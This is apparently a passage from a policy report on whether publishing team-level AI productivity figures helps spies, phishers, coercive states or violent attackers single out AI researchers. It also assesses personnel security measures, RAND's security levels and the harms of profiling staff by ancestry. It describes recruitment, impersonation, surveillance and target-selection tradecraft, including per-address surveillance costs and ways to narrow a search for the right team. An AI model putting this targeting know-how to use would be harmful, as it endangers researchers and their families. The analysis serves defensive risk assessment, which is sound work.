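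Court records can badly overstate the share of insiders who choose themselves. Suppose that ten insiders look for buyers on their own, and that intelligence officers pick another ten with the help of published reports. If investigators catch five of the first group but only one of the second, five of the six court cases will involve insiders who chose themselves, even though they made up half of the total. These numbers are invented, but investigators probably catch a larger share of the insiders who advertise themselves.

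Prosecutors then decide which of the detected cases to bring. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved another country. If he was right, similar thefts that benefited companies elsewhere may be missing from the record, and China's share of the known cases would overstate its share of the thefts. Lawful hiring is missing too, because prosecutors can't charge a competitor for offering a researcher a better job. Even official lists need careful reading, since the House committee's list includes people who sold counterfeit computer parts or obtained visas by fraud, alongside former intelligence officers who became spies.

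Some charges never lead to a finding. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) recounts how the Justice Department, in July 2026, dropped an economic espionage case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three of its subsidiaries after fifteen years. Guilty pleas like Gong's avoid a trial, so much of the evidence stays out of public view.

Even a full trial may not explain why a recruiter chose a particular person, because no one has to prove it. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors must show what the defendant took, that it was secret and valuable, and what the defendant intended. Ding's messages to Li became public because they were relevant to Ding's intentions. In Ji's case, the court learned what the eight people had in common, but the officers who wanted the background reports were in China, and so were any notes on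 how they chose those eight.

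## Phishing, surveillance and violence against chosen individuals

Few attempts to reach AI researchers end in court, since an email that a spam filter blocks seldom leads to a prosecution. Security companies, intelligence agencies and the police have recorded some of the attempts that did not. They sometimes caught the attacker while he was still working out whom to contact, so their records can show what he knew about his targets and where he might have learned it.

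### Emails to a handful of people

In May 2024 the email-security company Proofpoint reported that hackers had tried to install malicious software on the computers of fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection with one leading American AI organisation. The hackers wrote from a free email account and pretended to be having trouble with an AI tool. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* points out that phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or install software, rarely targets so few people.

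OpenAI later confirmed that the group had targeted some of its employees at both their work and personal email addresses. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the company's existing security controls kept the emails out of work inboxes. It is less clear what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which an employer's filters do not normally cover.

Proofpoint found that almost all the email addresses the hackers had used across their campaigns appeared to be publicly available. The hackers had the names of some people at the company, but they apparently did not know who did the technical work, because they wanted someone to connect them with "technical personnel". A report that singled out a team could have helped them find the right people, if they could also have found out who was on the team.

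Proofpoint could not confidently link the campaign to a particular state, though earlier evidence suggested that the operators spoke Chinese. It thinks they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It also notes a Reuters report from 8 May 2024 that the American government was working to limit Chinese access to such systems. The malicious files first appeared that same day, so the article is unlikely to have prompted the attack, though earlier fears of restrictions might have.

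A second campaign targeted people who write about AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) is the first public report on the China-aligned group behind it, which the company calls TA419. Mascellino (2026) writes in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that since at least April 2025 the group has tried to steal passwords from staff at think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors in the United States and Japan. In July 2026 its members impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and later the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited people to join a made-up advisory committee on AI policy or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake login page.

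Fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations received these emails, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university research centre. He found the invitation "slightly, nebulously off" and checked with others in the field. Proofpoint concluded that the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking, not only in stealing technology. Beijing has long denied carrying out such operations.

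The attackers chose these people for their expertise in AI regulation, export controls or national strategy, which such experts usually advertise. Anyone can find out who runs a university's technology policy centre, for example. An automation report would not have helped the attackers choose their targets.

The campaign does suggest that a report could also help an attacker impersonate its author. In February 2026 the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact a think-tank analyst, as Mascellino reports. Someone who puts their name to an automation report could be impersonated in the same way, and the report gives the impostor something to write about. Suppose one of the engineers who keep training runs stable at Corvane gets an email from someone claiming to have written Anthropic's September post. The email congratulates her on her team's fourfold gain and asks her to comment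 on a draft about how other companies could match it. She has a good reason to reply, and the sender needed no information about her team beyond what Corvane had published.

This risk depends much more on the report being public and topical than on how finely it breaks down the figures. The impostor could write almost as convincing an email about a company-wide figure. Leaving out individual authors' names, as OpenAI did in its two reports, removes one identity an impostor could assume, but TA419 easily found others.

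### Recruiters who wait for applications

When OpenAI investigated the hackers behind the 2024 emails, it found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. OpenAI said the users had asked for, among other things, variations on a job recruitment message they had already written. The message's intended recipients are not known.

False job offers are common enough that the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about them in June 2026. The Government of Canada's text, *Safeguarding our secrets*, accuses China's military intelligence services of using professional networking sites and job platforms to reach government and military staff, "and anyone with access to classified or privileged information". The officers or their affiliates pose as employees of consultancies, think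 tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for analysts in foreign policy and defence.

Chinese intelligence services used to contact their targets directly on LinkedIn. The Five Eyes agencies warn that they now increasingly post job advertisements and wait for applicants. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, the recruiters rank résumés by the applicants' likely access to sensitive information, then hold video interviews and ask for a trial report. They tell successful applicants that the client would like more privileged material, and the conversation usually moves to an encrypted app. Payment ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, so the $2,000 that the supposed consultant offered Corvane's engineer would be about normal.

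The agencies' list of people most at risk does not include researchers at AI companies. UK Defence Journal's *Five Eyes warn of Chinese spies posing as job recruiters* mentions holders of security clearances, military personnel, academics, journalists, freelance writers and think-tank employees. The agencies also don't say how many people fell for the fake recruiters. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegations were "entirely fabricated".

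If recruiters used job advertisements to reach AI researchers, a team-level figure would probably help them very little. At Tarnwell, for example, 25 of the 1,000 researchers have the know-how that a rival wants. If 20 of the 1,000 answer an advertisement, and the 25 are no more likely than their colleagues to apply, the recruiter can expect an average of 0.5 of them among the applicants. He can interview all 20 applicants, who have already told him which teams they work in. He might use a report to write an advertisement that appeals to people who keep training runs stable, but any competitor that trains large models already knows that such people exist.

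Senior executives can be singled out as targets without any research finding, because their roles are already public. Jensen Huang had been publicly known as Nvidia's chief executive for decades when reports emerged that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into those reports in November 2026 and said it had no reason to believe that the company's secrets were compromised, according to Gooding (2026), in *Nvidia investigates Chinese Spy Claims after CEO Jensen Huang admits affair*.

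### The surveillance of a defence company's staff

On 3 September 2026, a man in a silver Lexus followed a woman for nearly 30 miles as she drove north from her office in Palo Alto, California, towards San Francisco. She took back roads and turned into a grocery store's car park, but he stayed behind her, so she called the emergency services, who told her to drive to a police station. He gave up after she reached an officer. These details come from the charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian national, summarised in Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026).

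The FBI arrested D'iu on 30 October. Quinn (2026) reports in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* that a grand jury indicted him on 17 November, the day before the Justice Department announced the charges. He faces charges of acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and fraud with identity documents. The first charge carries up to ten years in prison, and he has not been convicted of any of them.

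The indictment describes the woman's employer, without naming it, as a large, publicly traded technology and defence business whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. In *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, Martin (2026) understands this to be Palantir, a data-analysis company that also sells AI software. Palantir did not answer his request for comment.

Prosecutors allege that people working for the Russian government recruited D'iu through Telegram. He flew from Istanbul to Mexico City in June and crossed the US border illegally. *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller, 2026) reports that his handlers then told him to buy laptops, phones and other equipment. They sent him to cafés near the office, where he photographed the screens of employees' laptops. He also carried a computer and Wi-Fi equipment that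 they could operate remotely to collect data from staff nearby. It is unclear from the filings whether they obtained any.

The handlers gave D'iu what the court papers call "target packages", which were profiles of employees, including one executive, with their home addresses, relatives, careers and supposed strengths and weaknesses. Inquisitr reports that FBI agents who searched his home found profiles of at least three people and a notebook with ten handwritten addresses, many of them employees' homes. His handlers had told him to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there. According to Martin, all four addresses in the messages that investigators describe belonged to employees.

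When the police first contacted D'iu about the pursuit, he told them he had wanted to ask the woman on a date. He then changed cars and phone numbers and went to Nevada on his handlers' orders. He later returned to the Bay Area and resumed work. By the time of the search, he had received three cash payments of $15,000 through couriers.

D'iu told investigators his handlers had said that he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was a target because it helped Ukraine fight Russia. The American prosecutor gives the same motive. So the employees became targets because of where they worked. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that the handlers cared about anyone's research or ranked staff by the value of what they knew.

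Some targets may have been chosen almost by chance. Security cameras recorded D'iu's car outside the office in the days before the pursuit, and the footage may show him trying to follow two other employees. If he was waiting for whoever drove out, the woman's name and job might not have mattered. But somebody had researched the people in the target packages in advance. A career history could come from a LinkedIn profile, and D'iu searched Google for employees' home addresses. How the handlers decided whom to research is not public.

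A team-level figure in an automation report would have been useless to anyone with these aims. The files are still relevant because they contain the sort of information a service would want for recruitment or blackmail, and they are evidence that a state's agents were prepared to compile it on ordinary employees of a Silicon Valley company. If the same service wanted a training method, it would already know how to find a researcher's home, and a report could help it choose which researcher to target.

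The risk of discovery gives a service a stronger reason than money to limit how many researchers' homes it checks. D'iu's known payments came to $45,000 for ten addresses, or $4,500 each. At that rate, checking the homes of all 1,500 of Corvane's research staff would cost roughly $6.75 million, and checking only those of the thirty people in its stability group would cost about $135,000. A large state could afford either. But the larger operation would need 150 people like D'iu, each of whom might be caught. He came to the attention of the police within about three months because one woman noticed his car.

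### Pressure through relatives and travel limits

A state can coerce a person more easily when that person, or someone they love, is already within its reach. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Russian security officers had gone to the Moscow home of Google's senior executive in Russia in September 2021. They gave her 24 hours to have an opposition voting app removed from Google's store or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, where the same men found her. The app disappeared from the store within hours. The officers wanted someone they could jail and whom her employer would want to protect. They had no interest in her technical knowledge, and her job title was enough to identify her.

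There seems to be no public case of a government threatening an AI company employee's relatives to obtain research, but the method is well documented in other settings. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew the elderly father of a former official from China to New Jersey to press his son to return and face corruption charges. They later left a note at the son's house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back to serve ten years in prison. American prosecutors learned of it because the family was in the United States and the group hired a private detective there. If officials in another country quietly visit an engineer's parents, the engineer has strong reason to keep silent, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred.

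Such pressure depends on where a person's family lives. The eight people in Ji Chaoqun's case were apparently chosen by origin. A service that similarly chose targets by family ties would start with Corvane's staff who have close relatives at home. Suppose there were forty of them among 1,500, including one engineer in the stability group. The service might otherwise choose arbitrarily among the forty, but a report that pointed to that group would make her the obvious target. She and her parents would be harmed even if she gave nothing away.

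Governments can also refuse to let people leave. In 2025 Chinese authorities barred an employee of the American patent office from returning home after he went to China to visit family. The Washington Post reported that he had not disclosed his government job on his visa application. Chinese officials evidently acted on something they learned about his employer, and no publication about his work seems to have been involved.

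Most known travel limits on AI researchers come from their own country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travelers might give away confidential information, or the Americans might detain an executive to gain an advantage in negotiations. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the US government's request in 2018, which was a precedent of sorts. China detained two Canadians days later and held them for almost three years.

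In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some of DeepSeek's staff. A year later, according to the Financial Times, China barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. Neither the company nor the authorities needed a document to find these people, since the company knew its own employees and the Manus founders were public figures.

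But publicity probably did matter in DeepSeek's case. The reported restrictions came within weeks of the release of R1, and an obscure laboratory would probably not have faced passport collection. The release made the staff appear more valuable, and an automation report could have a similar effect. A government that read that one of its own companies had made research four times faster might restrict the travel of the team responsible. Worries about team-level figures usually concern foreign spies, but this threat would come from the researchers' own government, and the company could not avoid it by reporting confidentially to that government.

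### Violence

In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas soon afterwards outside the company's headquarters. According to prosecutors, he was carrying a document that warned that AI endangered humanity and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Altman is perhaps the best-known person in the industry, so someone who wants to attack a symbol of AI doesn't need a breakdown of research productivity to choose him. Less famous staff would be at greater risk if such attackers began looking for the people who speed up AI progress the most.

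No campaign against AI researchers comparable to the attacks on Iranian nuclear scientists is known. Those attacks are the nearest historical comparison because Iran publicly blamed international documents that identified some of the scientists. The United Nations Security Council had begun sanctioning people in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes in December 2006. Its lists gave their names and short descriptions of their work, far more than any automation report would give.

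| Scientist or official | Attack | On the UN list beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Killed January 2010 | No |
| Majid Shahriari | Killed November 2010 | No |
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | Wounded November 2010, killed June 2025 | Yes, from March 2007 |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad | Killed July 2011 | No |
| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Killed January 2012 | No |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Killed November 2020 | Yes, from March 2007 |

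In November 2011 Iran complained to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites, that publishing scientists' names had made them targets. After Roshan's death two months later, an Iranian diplomat, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council there was a strong suspicion that the killers had used the Council's own sanctions list and the inspectors' interviews with scientists. Iranian officials said Roshan had met inspectors shortly before he died. The agency denied the charge. Its statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn in their work.

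Nobody has produced public proof that an inspector passed on a name, and the dates do not fit the accusation about the list very well. Four of the five people attacked between January 2010 and January 2012 had never been on it. Abbasi-Davani had been on it for more than three and a half years when a bomb wounded him, and Fakhrizadeh for more than thirteen when he was killed. These delays make it less likely that the attackers relied on the Council's list to choose their targets, though they may have needed years to prepare or to get approval.

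Comparing attack rates gives Iran's side a better argument. By January 2012 the Council had listed 41 people, some of them missile engineers or generals. Attackers had struck one of them and four unlisted people in the nuclear programme. If the programme employed 5,000 unlisted people, an assumed figure, the rate was about thirty times higher for those on the list. But the Council listed people because it considered them important, and the attackers presumably chose their victims for the same reason, so the list itself may not explain the higher rate. Meta's list of the most-cited researchers presents the same difficulty.

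The attackers also seem to have had much better information than the list contained. Israel, which Iran holds responsible, did not acknowledge the earlier killings. In 2021 Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi reported in The New York Times that an Israeli team had been waiting for Fakhrizadeh in Tehran in 2009, and that its commanders called off the operation at the last moment. The team had to know where he would be and when. His entry on the sanctions list described him as a senior defence ministry scientist and said that Iran had refused to let inspectors interview him, but it did not include his daily movements.

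Intelligence services also supplied some of the information that the agency's inspectors published. The agency's November 2011 report on possible weapons work, which described Fakhrizadeh's role, drew on material from more than ten governments. A service that recognised a name in the report may have supplied that name itself. In 2018 Israel stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and could then learn about the programme's staff from Iran's internal papers.

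An attacker in that position may already have the right names, in which case publication does not help narrow the search. A less capable attacker would have gained more from the list. Rezaeinejad's death suggests that technical publications can be just as informative, since the Associated Press reported that he had co-written a paper on a type of high-voltage switch that can also be used in a nuclear weapon. It is not known whether his killers had read it.

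In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme and killed at least fourteen scientists. Abbasi-Davani appears to be the only one of them who had been on the UN list. The timing looks more suspicious for Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, whom Israel killed about six weeks after the American government sanctioned him in May. But news reports describe Israeli preparations that began well before May, and allied governments often share intelligence before one of them announces sanctions. The announcement may have reflected a judgement that Israel had already made.

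The comparison with AI also fails when the attacker wants information. Killing a scientist can slow a programme or frighten his colleagues, but it does not reveal what he knew. A rival that wants Corvane's training methods needs its engineers alive and willing to talk. Only a state that wanted to stop Corvane's research would have a reason to kill them. It might use a published table to find the team that gains least from AI, because that team's work would be the hardest to continue with fewer people.

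## Personnel security in AI companies and its costs

A company can make attempts to recruit or coerce its staff less likely to succeed, though it cannot stop strangers from studying them. Personnel security reduces the risk from and to staff through measures such as vetting, briefings, limits on access, and support for people whom someone tries to recruit or threaten. AI companies have lately hired many more specialists in this work. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence by mid-November 2026, after 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16.

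Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. If that range holds for all 33 of Anthropic's hires, their salaries come to between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year, far less than the nine-figure packages Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers. These salaries are therefore a minor cost for a company of this size. Most of the other burdens of personnel security fall on the staff.

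### Checks on applicants

Before hiring, a company checks that applicants are who they say they are, have done the work they list, and have no hidden employer or sponsor. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors, as Anthropic did in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. A later version mentions "individuals seeking employment under false identities", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic writes that such people have already targeted it and that it expects more to do so. Another risk Anthropic lists is that rival companies, or groups working for a state, might put pressure on people it already employs.

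Lawyers tend to list every imaginable risk in these documents, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence that anyone has tried it. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has happened. Amazon's security chief described a similar problem in December 2025, saying the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

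Ordinary background checks can miss a good impostor. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing because he was using a real American's identity. The company caught him only because his new laptop began loading malicious software almost at once. He might have lasted much longer if he had just done his job and quietly gathered information.

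Vetting also can't detect an intention that someone hasn't formed yet. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure examined more than 120 insider cases for its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). Only 6% of the insiders had joined in order to abuse their access, while 76% decided to do so on their own after they were hired. Many of these cases involved fraud or leaks rather than espionage, and careful infiltrators are less likely to appear in such a study, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that a company focusing mainly on applicants is misdirecting its effort.

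The OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October had a background that would have satisfied most employers. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan et al., 2026) reports that he had attended MIT, worked at Meta, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. According to Ma, the Justice Department alleges that he was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. He has not been convicted, and even if the allegation is true, the contact may have begun after OpenAI hired him.

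### Who can enter a room or open a file

After hiring someone, a company controls what they can access. Constantin summarises a November 2026 Financial Times account, based partly on people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates private meeting rooms from public ones, with different entry rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

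OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. These steps show that the companies now treat their own employees as a possible route for theft, though not how well the measures work.

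Access limits can protect employees as well as files, because threatening an engineer who cannot open the training recipe will not produce it. But the limits deter a threat only if the person considering it knows about them. Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer, courted a GE engineer for most of a year before asking what was on his computer. A recruiter who had learned only that Corvane's stability group was four times faster might likewise pursue and pressure a member who had no access to the procedures.

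### Briefings, travel and a place to report

Staff are more likely to recognise an approach if someone has described one to them. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other companies now give counterintelligence training that covers "honeypots", people who use romance to get secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, lists these warning signs: a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. He was talking about executives, but an engineer who trains models could encounter the same signs at a conference.

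The best evidence on whether such training works comes from phishing, where companies can send harmless test emails and count the clicks, and it is not encouraging. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated campaigns to about 19,500 employees of a hospital system over eight months. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A recruiter who spends months on one person may be harder to spot than an email, though a face-to-face briefing may be more memorable than a web page.

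Reporting schemes look better. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious emails. Enough employees reported emails quickly for the company to detect new phishing campaigns, and they kept reporting throughout the study. One person who recognises an approach can warn the rest, so a company doesn't need everyone to recognise it.

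In the Tarnwell example, where a published figure identified the right team, a rival that approached all 20 people had a 64% chance of finding at least one who would cooperate. If briefings cut each person's chance of agreeing from 5% to 3%, the rival's chance would fall to 46%. If instead nobody became harder to persuade, but the third person approached told the company, which warned everyone and ended the campaign, the rival's chance would fall to 14%.

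Even with good reporting, the published figure would still increase the risk. A rival that had to stop after three approaches, and knew only that one of four teams had the know-how, would have about a 4% chance of success. The figure would make that chance nearly four times as high.

People will report an approach from a recruiter only if doing so is safe for them. An engineer who has already accepted $2,000 for a call has a reason to keep quiet, and the recruiter can use her silence to threaten her. Her company can weaken that threat by promising not to dismiss people who come forward early. If it responds to her report by removing her from her project and searching her messages, her colleagues will learn to say nothing. How a company treats the first few people who report may matter more than the wording of its policy.

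Many employers with secrets to protect ask staff to announce trips to certain countries, lend them an empty laptop and phone, and arrange a time to check in. The loaned devices protect the company's files, and the check-in means someone will notice quickly if the traveller is detained. But a rule that makes an employee ask permission to visit her parents begins to resemble the restrictions that DeepSeek's staff reportedly faced. A company can do little for an employee's relatives who live under the government pressuring her, but it can offer her legal help and, if she wants, move her off sensitive work without loss of pay or standing.

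The scale of the problem justifies some kind of personnel security scheme. Ken McCallum, then head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2023 that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the United Kingdom online. He did not say how many disclosed anything, so the figure is little help in judging whether warnings work. No AI company seems to have published how many approaches its staff report, and there appears to be no study of whether vetting or briefings have prevented recruitment at such a company.

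*China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) cites former FBI officials who said that technology companies and government officials have sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage because exposure might hurt business. A company that has just gone public has more reason than most to do so.

### When someone leaves

When an employee leaves, the company closes their accounts, collects their devices and reviews what they have copied recently. These checks can come too late, as they did with Ding, who had been uploading Google's files for a year before anyone looked back far enough to notice. An exit interview can also remind employees which knowledge is a trade secret, which helps them avoid breaking the law by accident in a new job.

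Researchers who leave still remember what they learned, but an employer can try to delay its use by paying them not to work for competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had done this with some staff in the United Kingdom, for up to a year. Some techniques give an advantage for only weeks, so much of the know-how would be out of date after a year, but a good researcher would also do no research during that time. California law voids such agreements in nearly all cases, so most of the leading American laboratories cannot use them where most of their staff work.

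### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the most widely used benchmark for an AI company's security. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
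|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

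The researchers considered 38 methods of attack, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. Their urgent recommendations include setting up a programme against insider threats and authorising fewer people to access the weights. They thought that companies could carry out most of these recommendations within about a year, and that no leading company had fully done so.

More than two years later, progress seems limited. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a company at that level can keep out criminal groups but not reliably a skilled team working for a state.

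Level 3 covers an insider acting alone. An insider backed by a government is a harder problem, mainly because a state can be patient and can put pressure on the insider's family. Money matters less, since the $1 million in the third row would pay for 500 calls at the $2,000 that the supposed consultant offered Corvane's engineer.

The benchmark is also a poor fit for know-how. The RAND researchers chose to study weights partly because weights are easier to protect. The files run to terabytes and most users never need to read them in full, so a company can keep copies in only a few places and limit how fast data leaves. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy out. A model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many researchers and engineers need to know it for their work. The same is true of most of what a recruiter would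 want from Corvane's stability group, so a company could reach level 5 for its weights and still have employees reveal its training methods in conversation.

The evidence on people is also more limited. Two of the 32 experts the researchers interviewed specialised in insider threats. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, fills part of this gap, but neither study measures how often bribery or extortion succeeds.

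### What governments offer

Companies cannot see most of what foreign intelligence services do, so they need governments to tell them. On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with those services. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at companies that build frontier models. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to help detect human intelligence operations.

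The witnesses argued for more resources, but the published account of the hearing contains no estimate of how many approaches a larger effort would stop. According to that account, recent executive orders give the FBI and the intelligence agencies a role in protecting quantum research from spies, while for AI the White House has asked security agencies to help but has not set up an equivalent framework.

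DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they help firms against foreign spies, while some executives complain that the help is often one-sided. If an agency knows that a foreign service has drawn up a list of Corvane's staff, the people on it would benefit most from a warning, but the agency may prefer to stay silent and watch who contacts them. That could help it catch the recruiter, at some risk to the engineers.

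Closer ties with government can also expose staff to pressure from that government. Anthropic states in its share filing that its public advocacy on AI policy could lead to visa measures against its employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). It does not identify any completed action of this kind. But employees whose right to stay in the country depends on a visa are easier for a government or anyone else to threaten.

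### False suspicion

Insider threats are rare, so even a good test for them flags mostly innocent people. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, worked through an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supported. If the threshold were strict enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. With a looser threshold, only 39 innocent people would fail, but the test would miss eight of the spies.

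American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Software that flags unusual downloads or working hours can, like lie detectors, produce many false alarms for each real threat, but it can at least give an investigator something specific to check. An engineer who copies many files at midnight may be stealing them or responding to a failed training run. AI companies have not published how many of their alerts are false or what happens to the people flagged.

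Some employers will be tempted to narrow the search for insiders by nationality or ancestry. Experts quoted in *China's spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026) say California appeals to Chinese intelligence partly because agents can blend in among its many Chinese residents. Even if they are right, being one of those residents is very weak evidence that someone is an agent. Suppose that Corvane has three insiders among its 1,500 research staff, and that half the staff, including two of the insiders, come from countries its security office worries about. Staff from those countries would then be twice as likely as other staff to be insiders, but the probability for any one of them would still be under 0.3%. Suspecting the whole group would mean wrongly suspecting 748 of 750 people while the third insider went unwatched.

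Researchers in the United States have faced the effects of such suspicion before. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions aimed at economic espionage and related offences. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that it had identified 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, about a quarter had been convicted, and only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including the one against Anming Hu.

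*Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Lee and Li, 2021) reports a survey of 1,949 scientists at American research universities, conducted while the initiative was running. Of the scientists of Chinese descent, 42% felt racially profiled by the government, compared with 9% of the others. About half felt considerable fear or anxiety that the government was watching them, compared with 12% of the others. The comparison group makes this survey more informative than most on the subject, though people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond.

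*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held posts at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed the survey, so the sample probably overrepresents people with grievances. Thinking about leaving also does not mean that someone will leave, and most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in America.

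The effects on collaboration went beyond the people under investigation. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared US-based life scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the first group became less productive than the second. They were still free to work with colleagues in China, but many evidently thought it unwise.

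All three studies concern universities, where scientists depend on public grants and expect to publish with foreign colleagues. AI companies pay more and already keep their work secret, so their staff may tolerate more suspicion or find it easier to leave for a competitor.

### Fewer recruits and slower work

AI companies have a lot to lose if foreign researchers stop applying. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. When a list of 44 members of Meta's superintelligence team leaked in July 2025, the investor Deedy Das counted half of them as coming from China and three-quarters as first-generation immigrants. Both sets of figures are a little old, and Das's count is informal, but a company that avoided hiring Chinese or other foreign researchers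 would lose a large share of the best candidates.

Anthropic also lists immigration limits among the constraints on its technical hiring. Dwoskin and colleagues report that in April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called for a faster route to citizenship for foreign hires, whom she described as a "national strategic asset". Her proposal would also be a security measure, because no one could coerce employees who had become citizens by threatening their visas.

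American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. A company may therefore have to ask some staff about their nationality without using the answer to reject them. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that it had mixed export checks with hiring and made it harder for lawful immigrants to get jobs.

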